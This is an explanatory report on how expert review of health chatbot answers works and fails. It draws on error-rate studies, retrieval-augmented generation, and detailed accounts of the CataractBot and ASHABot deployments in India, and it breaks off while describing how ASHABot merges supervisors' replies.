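# Expert review of medical chatbot answers: why it fails in practice and how to prevent false health advice

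## What expert review of chatbot health answers is and what it must catch

Expert review of a health chatbot means that a qualified person, usually a doctor, nurse or trained health worker, checks the chatbot's answer to a health question and approves, corrects or rejects it. Developers also call this "expert-in-the-loop". These chatbots run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. OpenAI's physicians grade sample answers to improve the model, but nobody checks each reply before the user reads it. Experts review individual answers in smaller services that hospitals, charities and research groups run for their own patients or staff. The reviewer's job is to catch bad advice before it hurts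 anyone.

### How a language model comes to give false advice

A language model learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow others. Further training favours answers that people rate as correct and helpful. Unless developers add a lookup, no step compares the finished answer with a medical reference. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text covered the subject often and consistently, but the model writes just as fluently when coverage was thin or contradictory.

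Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists wrong drug doses, made-up diseases and citations of non-existent research as typical cases. It adds that such errors are hard to spot because models estimate the reliability of their own answers poorly and often provide no authoritative source that a clinician could check.

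Invented facts are the most familiar fault in chatbot health answers. For example, chatbots have named body parts that do not exist, according to a safety report described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Most inventions are less obvious. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited answers about European heart guidelines, and experts confirmed 59 entries as true hallucinations. Of these, 42.4% gave a wrong numeric threshold, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% fabricated an attribution, which the auditors considered the most dangerous kind of hallucination. A reviewer can't tell a slightly wrong blood-pressure cut-off from a correct one without knowing the number or looking it up.

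A harmful omission is missing information that the patient needs. Suppose a chatbot names the right antibiotic for a bladder infection but does not mention that fever and back pain are reasons to seek urgent care. Every sentence in the answer is true, so the reviewer must think of a better answer and compare the two to notice what is missing.

Chatbots sometimes give guidance that was once correct but is now outdated. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that leading models still recommended banned medicines in tests. The cardiology auditors attributed 37 of their 606 flagged instances to mismatched guideline versions, which they counted separately from hallucinations. A reviewer who learned the old guidance may well make the same mistake.

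Advice can also be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. The standard advice on what to eat before an operation suits most people but not a person with diabetes. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024), a study of a chatbot for eye-surgery patients in India, quotes a doctor who did not know how to answer this question because the chat did not show whether the patient was diabetic. Medical training does not help much here if the reviewer cannot see the patient's history.

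### Retrieval-augmented generation

The commonest technical defence is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant passages first and the model writes its answer from them. The passages come from a knowledge base, a collection of approved documents and answers. In CataractBot the process ran as follows:

1. Hospital staff assembled the documents, among them consent forms, frequently asked questions and instructions for before and after surgery.
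2. Software cut the documents into chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
3. When a question arrived, the software searched for the three chunks most relevant to it.
4. The language model, GPT-4, received the question and the three chunks, with an instruction to answer from them alone. If they did not contain the answer, the patient got a fixed "I don't know" response.

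Having a chatbot answer from retrieved documents helps prevent invented facts, and also outdated guidance if somebody keeps the documents current. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 general and specialist language models with four commercial clinical tools that use retrieval, and the four tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error. But errors in the documents can carry over into the answers. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for Indian community health workers that gave nine inaccurate answers in its pilot, three of them because of discrepancies, such as inconsistent doses, in government-approved documents. A search that misses the relevant passage can also cause an omission, and no general document contains the patient's own history.

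### How often current models err

The field studies of expert review mostly used GPT-4-generation models from 2023 and 2024. Two sets of tests allow a comparison with GPT-5, released in 2025. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used an AI judge to score each model's replies against physicians' replies, using 948 question-and-answer pairs from 238 real patient consultations. OpenAI published its own models' error rates on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with physician-written grading criteria.

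| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *ThReadMed-QA*: wrong | 11.7% | 11.3% |
| *ThReadMed-QA*: partly correct | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| *ThReadMed-QA*: correct | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| HealthBench, hard conversations: hallucinations | 15.8% | 1.6% (reasoning version) |
| HealthBench, urgent situations: errors | 20.6% | 0.4% (reasoning version) |

By OpenAI's count, hallucinations fell to a tenth. In *ThReadMed-QA*, the share of wrong answers hardly moved, though many partly correct answers became correct. OpenAI's figure counts inaccurate statements, while the *ThReadMed-QA* judge also marked a reply down when it departed from what one physician had told the patient. Any single figure for how often chatbots are wrong depends on what is counted as wrong, so neither number is *the* error rate of GPT-5.

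Newer models have improved further. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of ChatGPT health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share itself. In the same announcement, it reported that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access.

Omissions have proved more stubborn. Wu and colleagues tested models of spring 2026 on written consultations between general doctors and specialists, and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Their automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and the cases were harder than most patients' questions. (Doing nothing at all carried potential for severe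 harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system still beat no advice.)

*IatroBench* (2026), a test devoted to omission, also found that all six models showed measurable harm from what they left out. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for harmful statements. Clinicians who grade chatbot answers by hand look for both kinds of error. In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had specialists in prenatal care and young adults' mental health annotate 540 answers for completeness and factual accuracy.

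An audit reported in HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) gives a more alarming figure, rating half of all chatbot answers "problematic". But CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the audit tested the models of February 2025 with questions designed to push them towards misinformation. The figure is therefore not an error rate for current models on ordinary questions. *ClinEdge* (2026) calls for the same caution, since it tested seven current assistants on real cases that clinicians had picked in the expectation that pattern matching would fail. It found that assistants from different companies failed in the same places, so a second model may miss the first one's errors.

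The error rates in the older field studies are therefore out of date. The reviewer's task has probably not become proportionally easier, because more of the remaining serious faults are missing information, which is harder to notice than a false statement.

### The forms review can take

Designers of a reviewed chatbot have to decide which answers the expert sees. In CataractBot, every medical answer went to a surgeon. In ASHABot, the health workers' supervisors received only the questions to which the chatbot had replied "I don't know". This saves a great deal of work, but the supervisors never see a confident wrong answer. A third option is to audit a sample of answers. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward this, because they think continuously checking every case is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable for clinicians.

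The timing of the review matters at least as much. An expert can approve an answer before the patient sees it, or the patient can get the answer at once and the expert's verdict later, perhaps hours later. The CataractBot team chose to review answers after delivery because hospital staff feared that patients left waiting would call the hospital repeatedly or search the internet instead. That fear is reasonable, but a patient may act on a bad answer before the verdict arrives. The same team suggested that services for riskier conditions such as cancer might send only verified answers.

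Either one expert or a pool of reviewers can check a chatbot's answers. A single named doctor can take responsibility for the advice, and patients tend to trust a doctor they have met. A pool suits reviewers with less training, whose individual answers may be unreliable, but each extra reply adds to the wait. ASHABot required replies from at least three supervisors before it combined them into one.

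### Why developers adopted it

In the talk *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* (Ho and Jain), Mohit Jain, who led the Indian projects at Microsoft Research, gives several reasons for having chatbots draft health answers and experts check them. By his figure, India has about seven doctors for every 10,000 people, and patients repeatedly ask similar questions, so chatbot drafts could help those doctors serve more patients. Experts should check the drafts because language models make errors, and patients trust an answer more when they learn that their own doctor has checked it. He adds that the companies that supply the models tell developers not to rely on them alone in health care.

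The CataractBot paper presents that last reason as a matter of compliance. Ramjee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their design followed OpenAI's usage policies, which barred developers from providing tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional". In *API usage policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the maker of a health app asked how a professional could possibly review private messages in real time. According to a later post in the thread, OpenAI's legal department accepted an app on conditions that included keeping its information general and making no medical recommendations.

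In October 2025 OpenAI replaced "review" with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", though it said this was "not a new change to our terms", according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, keep the phrase and now forbid people to build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A separate clause bars the automation of high-stakes medical actions without human review. Compared with 2024, the rule on advice is stricter about who must take part (someone with a licence) but vaguer about what that person must do. OpenAI does not define "appropriate", so it is unclear whether a doctor who helped write the knowledge base but never saw an answer would qualify.

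Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person meaningfully review an individual medical recommendation, with the power to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. A service that sent personal medical advice and had it checked afterwards would break this rule. General health information is exempt, so a service that kept to general instructions about cataract surgery could argue that the rule did not apply.

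Safety is probably not the only reason for such terms. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes them as a way for AI companies to move liability onto users. A company can require that a professional take part, but this doesn't ensure that the professional will notice the errors.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *e* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are faulty, *r* the share of those faulty answers that an expert reviews before the patient acts, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of reviewed faulty answers that the expert notices and corrects. The share of all answers that are faulty and still reach patients uncorrected is then

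*e*(1 − *r* · *d*).

A hypothetical service gives 1,000 answers, with *e* = 5%, *r* = 60% and *d* = one third, which is close to the detection rate found in an experiment with American doctors. Fifty of the answers are faulty. The expert reviews 30 of these in time and corrects 10, so the other 40 are not corrected in time.

| Change to the illustration | Faulty answers that reach patients, per 1,000 |
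|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Experts review every answer in time (*r* = 100%) | 33 |
| Experts notice every fault they review (*d* = 100%) | 20 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors (*e* = 2.5%) | 20 |

Because *r* and *d* multiply, a low value of one limits what raising the other can achieve. Faster review helps little while reviewers miss two out of three faults. Halving the chatbot's errors does as much good as making the reviewers perfect, and looks easier.

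The formula is crude because it gives a missing instruction to go to hospital the same weight as a slightly wrong threshold, and it uses one detection rate for all faults even though some are much easier to spot than others. It also leaves out harm caused by the expert. Wu and colleagues gave American physicians access to GPT-5.4 while they wrote treatment plans. The physicians often dropped appropriate recommendations the model had offered, and their plans scored lower than those of leading models working alone. They were writing their own plans rather than checking a draft, but a reviewer who cuts a sound warning from an answer would do the same kind of harm.

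Competent doctors can miss obvious errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues argue that better models can make this worse, because people trust accurate models more and the remaining errors become harder to see. Reviewers also have little incentive to check carefully. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 19 times out of 20, and would look no different from a careful one in ordinary work, at least until a patient came to harm.

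Careful checking also takes time that clinicians don't have. At one minute each, 1,000 answers take almost 17 hours to check. One CataractBot doctor estimated only 15 to 20 seconds per question, or four to six hours for 1,000. But long answers take longer to check. GPT-5's replies in *ThReadMed-QA* averaged 386 words, compared with 62 for the physicians' replies, and just reading 1,000 GPT-5 replies at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would take nearly 27 hours. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked one question, checking the answers at a minute each would take about 96,000 reviewers a 40-hour week.

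## CataractBot: surgeons who check every answer

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. Surgeons replace the lens with an artificial one, and patients usually go home the same day with instructions about eye drops, food, washing and exercise. Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore does more than 50 of these operations a day. Its staff worked with Microsoft Research to build CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about the operation from patients and their "attendants", the relatives or friends who accompany them. The surgeon who is due to operate is supposed to check every medical answer. A patient coordinator, who schedules operations and explains the preparations, checks the answers about dates, phone numbers and insurance.

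### How a question travels through the system

Ho and Jain give the example of a patient who asks when they can wash their hair after surgery. GPT-4 classifies the message as medical, logistical or small talk and writes an answer from the knowledge base, which began as about 30 pages of hospital documents. In the example, the answer is three days, and the patient receives it about nine seconds after asking. A question-mark icon shows that nobody has verified it yet. Patients can write or speak in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu, but the experts see only an English version, so a translation error can distort the question for both the chatbot and the surgeon.

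At the same time the surgeon gets a message with the question, the chatbot's answer and a few details about the patient, such as age. Below it is the question "Is the answer accurate and complete?" and three options:

- "Yes" turns the patient's question mark into a green tick and sends a notice that the doctor has verified the answer.
- "No" turns it into a red cross and asks the patient to wait for a correction.
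- "Send to Patient Coordinator" passes the question on.

The surgeon in the example taps "No" and types a few characters meaning two weeks. GPT-4 merges the correction with the original answer, and the patient then reads, beside a green tick, that it is better not to wash their hair for two weeks. Because GPT-4 does this merging, surgeons can write corrections in shorthand, as one did in the pilot by typing "Btr to book an appt".

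The surgeon does not see this final version, because the designers left out a second review to save the doctors time. A ticked answer can therefore contain wording that no doctor has read. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, checked 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that GPT-4 had incorporated all of them properly, but with a sample of that size, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

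Surgeons can't check their phones while they operate, and the patient has the unverified answer while the question waits for review. If the operating doctor hasn't responded within three hours, the system also sends the question to a senior "escalation" doctor, and either of them can deal with it. Both get a reminder after six hours, and at 8 am, noon and 4 pm they get a list of every question that has waited longer than that. Coordinators have the same arrangement.

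Corrections also feed back into the knowledge base. In the pilot, a senior surgeon received a spreadsheet at 8 pm each day, chose the answers that would be useful to other patients, and edited them where necessary. The system added the approved entries at 3 am. GPT-4 had instructions to use these entries over the original documents if the two conflicted. The next patient who asks about shampoo should get the answer "two weeks" at once, without the surgeon having to correct it again.

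The team released the underlying software as an open-source platform, *BYOeB* (Build Your Own expert Bot). It includes the scripts for escalation, reminders and the emailed spreadsheet. The developers state in its documentation that an expert needs to verify every response, but at Sankara the software could only remind experts to do so.

### The pilot

The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024 with 49 patients and attendants, four doctors and two coordinators. The users sent 343 messages. Doctors approved 69.8% of the answers to medical questions, and coordinators approved 58.6% of the answers to logistical ones. Many of the responses they did not approve were "I don't know", but the experts also rejected 44 actual answers, about one in six of those they checked.

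Patients and attendants said that verification was the main reason they trusted the service. One attendant said that trust "only came when I saw the green tick mark". Some had signed up because they saw the service as a way to reach their doctor. But four participants said that after a red cross showed that an expert had corrected an answer, they had less trust in answers that were not yet verified, and one wondered whether to trust the chatbot at all.

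The researchers treated this as a drawback and considered whether future versions should send only verified answers. For safety, it looks more like a benefit, because patients should be wary of unverified answers if one in six is wrong or incomplete. It would be more worrying if they ignored the icons. The pilot did not test whether people waited for the tick before they acted, which matters most when experts review answers after they are sent.

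CataractBot gave instant answers to keep patients from searching the internet while they waited for a doctor, but this only partly worked. Participants with urgent questions went online to double-check the unverified answer, and those who got an "I don't know" response also looked elsewhere.

Experts checked answers during breaks or at home, and most described the extra work as small. Doctors rarely looked at their phones on the two or three days a week when they operated, and the escalation experts verified 37.5% of the checked answers. These senior staff had usually not met the patient and could give only general replies. Even a doctor who knew the patient could find it hard to answer in writing. When an attendant asked whether an operation could wait until February, the doctor replied "Please come and check". The attendant was annoyed because the patient had already had a full examination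 and another visit would take two or three hours.

Doctors also knew that patients could keep their written answers. One said they had to be "very lawyer-like" in case a message caused them trouble later. This could make reviewers more careful, or it could lead them to answer defensively, for example by telling every patient to come in.

A small error also got through review during the pilot. The senior surgeon approved a knowledge base entry in which the hospital's phone number had an extra digit, and CataractBot gave the wrong number to three people before somebody corrected the entry.

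### Twenty-four weeks of verdicts

The larger study ran from December 2023 to May 2024, starting before the pilot had ended. A preprint appeared in 2024, and Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues published the journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, in December 2025. Where the two versions differ, the figures here come from the journal article.

Coordinators signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent a total of 1,992 messages. Every reply went to one of seven experts (five doctors and two coordinators), except replies to 195 small-talk messages.

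| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Replies sent to experts | 1,268 | 529 |
| Marked accurate and complete | 1,065 | 282 |
| Marked wrong or incomplete | 195 | 124 |
| Never checked | 8 | 123 |
| "I don't know" responses (included above) | 118 | 123 |
| "I don't know" responses marked accurate and complete | 32 | 16 |

The headline result is that doctors accepted 84.5% of the medical answers they checked, which were all but eight. That figure counts "I don't know" responses, which contain no advice, so a figure without them is more useful for assessing false advice. Doctors checked 1,145 actual answers to medical questions and rejected 112 of them, or 9.8%.

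Most of the rejected answers were incomplete rather than false. Doctors added information in two thirds of medical corrections, and many of these additions answered questions the chatbot had met with "I don't know". Only 7.8% of medical corrections changed a fact, and Sachdeva and colleagues note that these changes often reflected the doctor's own preference. Judging by the doctors' verdicts, perhaps 1% of medical answers contained a wrong statement.

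The researchers found hallucinations, which they defined as information that was not in the retrieved documents, in only five answers (0.3%). In one case, a patient typed just "Reports?" and the chatbot, which had no access to patient records, replied that the surgical team already had the test reports and would take all necessary preventive measures. This was dangerous because a patient whose abnormal result had been lost would have stopped asking about it.

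The definition of a hallucination excludes errors that the chatbot faithfully repeats from its knowledge base, so the phone number with the extra digit would not have counted. The 0.3% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 mostly stuck to its documents, but it doesn't measure what share of answers were false.

### Two hours and forty minutes

The experts took an average of 160 minutes to give a verdict (standard deviation 135 minutes), and they were no quicker with answers that needed correcting. According to the preprint by Sachdeva and colleagues, 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to an escalation expert.

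The answers waited because the surgeons were busy with other things; checking them was too little work to explain the delay. The experts together received about 11 answers a day, of which seven or eight went to the doctors. At 20 seconds each, the upper end of one CataractBot doctor's estimate, checking all 1,268 medical answers would take about seven hours. Experts needed another 1.6 minutes on average to supply a correction after tapping "No", which adds about five hours for the doctors. The total is roughly 12 hours of work over 24 weeks, shared among five people, not counting interruptions or the senior surgeon's work on the knowledge base.

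The 271 patient-attendant pairs in the study asked an average of 4.7 medical questions per pair. If a busier service had 50 pairs a day asking at that rate, doctors would have to check more than 230 medical answers a day, which would take a little over two hours. A large hospital could probably manage this, but it would have to set aside the time.

A patient can easily wait 160 minutes to learn when they can wash their hair, but one who asks at bedtime whether to eat breakfast before surgery may not see the correction in time. Users asked 14% of the medical questions on the day before the operation. Sachdeva and colleagues did not report the waiting time for these questions separately, and the system did not prioritize them.

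### Why a quarter of logistical questions went unchecked

Experts ignored 23% of the logistical questions but fewer than 1% of the medical ones. The shares in the preprint are slightly higher, at 25% and 1.3%. The difference matches 18 answers, eight of them medical, that experts marked as wrong but never corrected. The users who had asked those questions saw a red cross and a message to wait, but got no further reply through the chatbot.

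Most of the trouble arose on the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know what time to come. CataractBot had no access to the schedule, so it replied "I don't know", and users asked again. One attendant asked when to arrive, then tapped nine of the chatbot's suggested questions in a row looking for the answer. Two coordinators had to handle all these questions.

As a second explanation, Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that experts often ignored patient-specific questions because answering them did nothing to reduce their future workload. A doctor's correction to general advice on swimming enters the knowledge base and saves work later, but if a coordinator tells one patient to arrive at 7 am, the next patient will still ask when to arrive.

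This is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for any service that relies on busy staff. But the message logs record only that experts did not reply, not why. The rush of repeated questions alone might explain it. The hospital was also supposed to phone attendants the day before surgery to confirm the schedule, so coordinators may have assumed that the call would answer the questions.

An unanswered question about arrival times is mostly a nuisance, but the coordinators, who were not doctors and answered less reliably, also received some medical questions. Doctors passed them about 100 questions. The researchers checked a sample of the questions that experts had redirected and found that the chatbot had classified all of them correctly. The doctors had delegated easy medical questions, such as what light meal to eat before surgery.

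The researchers suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's patient management system so that it can answer personal questions itself. This would remove much of the coordinators' repetitive work, but it would also give the chatbot access to private records, and reviewers would have to check personal answers against the patient's file.

### What the acceptance rate can and cannot prove

Experts marked 65.6% of answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. This is an increase of 19 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms, although the published abstracts give it as 19%. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing knowledge base.

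Part of the improvement came from fewer "I don't know" responses, which fell by 7.8%, probably also in percentage points. Over the whole study, experts accepted 83% of actual answers and 20% of "I don't know" responses (counting those they ignored as not accepted). Replacing 7.8 points of "I don't know" responses with actual answers would therefore raise acceptance by about five points. The other 14 points must come from better answers, easier questions or more lenient reviewers, but the published figures do not separate these.

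If reviewers never reject a good answer, the rejection rate is *e* times *d*, where *e* is again the share of faulty answers and *d* is the detection rate. The doctors' rejection rate of roughly 10% could mean that 10% of answers were faulty and the doctors noticed every fault, or that 20% were faulty and they noticed half. Rejections would fall over time if the chatbot improved, but also if the doctors got used to tapping "Yes".

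To tell these apart, somebody has to check the doctors' verdicts. A second surgeon could have rated a random sample of approved answers without knowing the first surgeon's decision, but Sachdeva and colleagues report no such check. The senior surgeon who maintained the knowledge base reviewed only the corrections, so wrongly approved answers were not checked again.

Doctors marked 32 of 118 "I don't know" responses to medical questions as accurate and complete, which gives some reason to doubt their verdicts, since a reply that contains no answer can hardly be complete. The fixed text also told patients to schedule a consultation if they needed a doctor, and some doctors may have agreed with that. Others may have tapped "Yes" without reading closely. Either way, the patient received a green tick on a response that didn't answer the question. Judging by the pilot's totals, its experts seem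 to have rejected all 57 "I don't know" responses they saw, so the standard may have slipped. If we count the 32 as failures, acceptance of medical answers falls from 84.5% to 82%.

The study also had no comparison group of patients who used the chatbot without review or had only the hospital's usual phone line. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about patient satisfaction and staff workload. It limits conclusions about safety even more. They did not measure whether anyone came to harm, followed a wrong answer or changed what they did after a correction. Cataract surgery is fairly safe, so a study of 318 users would probably have been too small to detect a difference in complications. The researchers came from Microsoft and the hospital, which they declared as a potential conflict of interest.

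The study shows that surgeons at a busy hospital will keep checking a small number of medical answers for six months and leave hardly any unchecked. That was not obvious in advance. The number of errors they caught is unknown.

### When surgeons edit drafts

In a later experiment at the same hospital group, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025, *Editing with AI*) recruited nine eye surgeons from Sankara's branches in Hyderabad and Jaipur. The surgeons answered each of 144 common questions from the CataractBot deployment in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from GPT-4o, and telling GPT-4o how to change the draft. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

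| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed, out of 144 | – | 34 | 51 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Surgeons who started from a draft produced answers that their colleagues rated as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Those written from scratch were often very brief, averaging 90 characters, and left things out. One answer about rest after surgery told the patient only that bed rest was unnecessary and that they could resume daily activities.

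However, most of these answers were drafts the surgeons had left unchanged (110 of 144 when they could edit directly), and nobody rated the original versions of the drafts they changed. The experiment therefore shows that surgeons do better with a draft than without one, but not that their changes improved the drafts.

The surgeons caught some real errors. One corrected a GPT-4o answer that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, explaining that some steps do use needles. A surgeon also corrected its advice to go without food for six hours before the operation, pointing out that two hours were enough. Six hours is the rule for general anaesthesia, but cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic.

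They also left some flaws in the drafts uncorrected. One draft told patients to wait a week before a "head bath", Indian English for a bath that includes washing one's hair. A surgeon who normally advises two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Others admitted that they sometimes skipped small corrections when a draft seemed good enough. One worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". Sharma and colleagues describe this as automation bias. It could also explain CataractBot's rising acceptance rate, although these were different surgeons using a newer model in a test with no patients waiting.

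The review times suggest why a tired surgeon might approve drafts that need changes. Going by the averages in the table, surgeons spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged, enough to read the question and some 60 words of answer once. Changing a draft took 50 seconds, about as long as writing a new answer, so a surgeon who noticed a minor fault could save about half a minute by ignoring it.

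Shorter answers are easier to follow, but reviewers who edit for length can also remove useful information. Surgeons made 63 deletions, mostly because they found the drafts too long for patients. They almost always cut closing lines such as "consult your doctor", and one removed a sentence saying that medication used during surgery might cause drowsiness, though patients may well have heard this from a nurse.

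The third method resembles CataractBot's, since the surgeon types a comment and the model rewrites the answer. Sharma and colleagues found five cases in which GPT-4o did not do what the surgeon had asked. In one, it removed the second sentence of an answer instead of the third. The surgeons noticed such mistakes because the screen highlighted every change, and they could go back. CataractBot's surgeons had no such view. Showing them the rewritten answer would take a few seconds per correction, which seems worthwhile when the correction concerns a dose or a deadline.

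### Ten days or two weeks

In the 24-week study, washing one's hair led to an open disagreement between surgeons. Sachdeva and colleagues describe how it unfolded:

1. CataractBot told a patient that they could take a head bath ten days after surgery.
2. A surgeon marked the answer as accurate and complete.
3. Another surgeon rejected the same advice and wrote "Ideally wait for 2 weeks."
4. The senior surgeon in charge of the knowledge base added this correction to it, although it conflicted with the advice already there.
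5. From then on the chatbot's answer varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days", and individual surgeons kept correcting it to suit their own preference.

When passages in the knowledge base disagree, the answer depends on which ones the search returns and how the model combines them. A patient who rephrases the question the next day could get different advice.

In another case, a surgeon told a patient to wait a month before using a sewing machine, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks for the knowledge base. Another surgeon rejected the chatbot's advice that a patient could go back to their usual diet, saying that oily food causes coughing, which strains the eye.

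Because of disagreements like these, the answer "ten days" counted as correct when one surgeon reviewed it and as an error when another did. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often the chatbot agreed with the surgeon on duty. Nobody compared the answers with clinical evidence or a national guideline. Some rejected answers were probably fine, and some accepted ones may have been poor advice that the surgeon also believed.

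Either answer about hair washing is unlikely to cause much harm. The chatbot could give the longer period, two weeks, which would satisfy both surgeons. But longer is not always safer. A longer fast before surgery, for instance, may cause low blood sugar in a person with diabetes.

Sachdeva and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to show the person who maintains the knowledge base the existing entries on a subject before they add a new one. This would take little effort and would have exposed the conflict at step 4. The second is to give each doctor a separate section of the knowledge base, so that patients get only their own surgeon's advice.

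Separate sections would stop the contradictions and probably reduce the number of corrections, but they would leave the disagreement unresolved. If one surgeon's advice was out of date, the chatbot would repeat it to all of that surgeon's patients, and the acceptance rate would be high because the surgeon would approve it every time.

Alternatively, the hospital's surgeons could agree on one answer before the chatbot gives it to anyone. In the editing experiment, one surgeon argued that a hospital would want this, with all its doctors giving the same date for a follow-up visit. Others preferred to adapt their advice to the patient. One pointed out that a villager may swim in a borewell and a city dweller in a pool, so the right answer about swimming can differ. A shared answer with stated exceptions seems safest for questions on topics such as fasting and medication, where a wrong answer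 could hurt a patient.

### Expansion to three hospitals

CataractBot later spread from Bangalore to Sankara's hospitals in Hyderabad and Jaipur. Ho and Jain report that more than 3,000 patients used it over 9 to 12 months, that it answered more than 10,000 questions, and that more than 20 doctors were verifying the answers.

These figures work out at roughly 27 to 37 questions a day, or fewer than two per doctor. Experts in the 24-week study had about the same load. The service has grown by recruiting more doctors as well as more patients, so it is not yet a test of how carefully a surgeon checks 50 answers in a day. The larger service also offers patients a verified answer if somebody has asked a similar question before, which should keep the load down.

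Microsoft's *HealthBots* lists two related services besides ASHABot. DRBot is for patients at Sankara who have diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. OncoBot, which Microsoft developed with Kasturba Medical College in Manipal, answers questions from people undergoing cancer treatment. CataractBot's designers had suggested holding back every answer to this group until a doctor approved it.

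## ASHABot: supervisors asked only when the bot has no answer

CataractBot's doctors could check every medical answer because they received only seven or eight a day. A chatbot for India's community health workers, officially called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), has to handle far more questions. India has more than 1.04 million ASHAs, according to IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026).

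An ASHA is a local woman who looks after about 1,000 people. She visits pregnant women and newborn babies, helps with check-ups and deliveries, and gives advice on vaccination and contraception. The government gives her three to four weeks of initial training and pays her by the task. Her supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife (ANM), who has 18 months of training and a regular job in a small clinic. In the part of Rajasthan where researchers tested ASHABot, one or two ANMs serve four or five villages, and an ASHA sees her ANM about once a week.

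ASHAs forget some questions before the weekly meeting and leave others unasked out of embarrassment. Some ASHAs feared being scolded for not knowing the basics, and one did not want to discuss vaginal discharge with a male doctor. ASHABot lets them ask privately. Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit that makes software for health workers, built it with Microsoft Research on the same platform as CataractBot. An ASHA types or speaks in Hindi on WhatsApp, or taps a suggested question, and GPT-4 answers within seconds. The knowledge base holds around 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*.

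### Why ANMs see only the unanswered questions

Ramjee and colleagues had ANMs handle only the "I don't know" cases because ANMs were already overstretched and checking every answer would not scale. Khushi Baby's *Turning data into action for India's public health system* estimates that a community health worker spends more than 50 hours a month on data entry alone.

The team also tried to make "I don't know" responses rarer. Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and the first version of the chatbot could not answer 76 of them. The team added documents on the missing subjects and went through this process twice.

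In a pilot with test users, the chatbot still replied "I don't know" to 75 of 374 questions, mostly because of language errors. "Asha" is the Hindi word for hope, so translation into English could turn a question about an ASHA into one about hope. Speech recognition often turned "Antara", the Indian name of a contraceptive injection, into "Anna". The team then gave GPT-4 the Hindi question along with the English translation, and made a small dictionary of misheard words.

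Asking supervisors only when the bot has no answer makes sense because their time is scarce, but it protects patients from false advice only if GPT-4 replies "I don't know" whenever its answer would be wrong. It won't do that if the search finds a passage on a similar subject, or if the source document contains an error.

### How several replies become one answer

Because a single ANM may not know the answer, ASHABot asks several of them and merges their replies:

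1. The software sends ANMs a prompt asking them to answer a question. An ANM who responds "Yes" receives the question, with the original recording if the ASHA spoke it.
2. The ANM types or records a reply.
3. GPT-4 discards irrelevant replies. Once at least three relevant ones have arrived, it writes an answer based on what most of the ANMs said.
4. If there are fewer than three relevant replies, or the vote ends in a tie, the software asks more ANMs.
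5. The ASHA gets the merged answer without the ANMs' names. Doctors on the research team approve anything that goes into the knowledge base.

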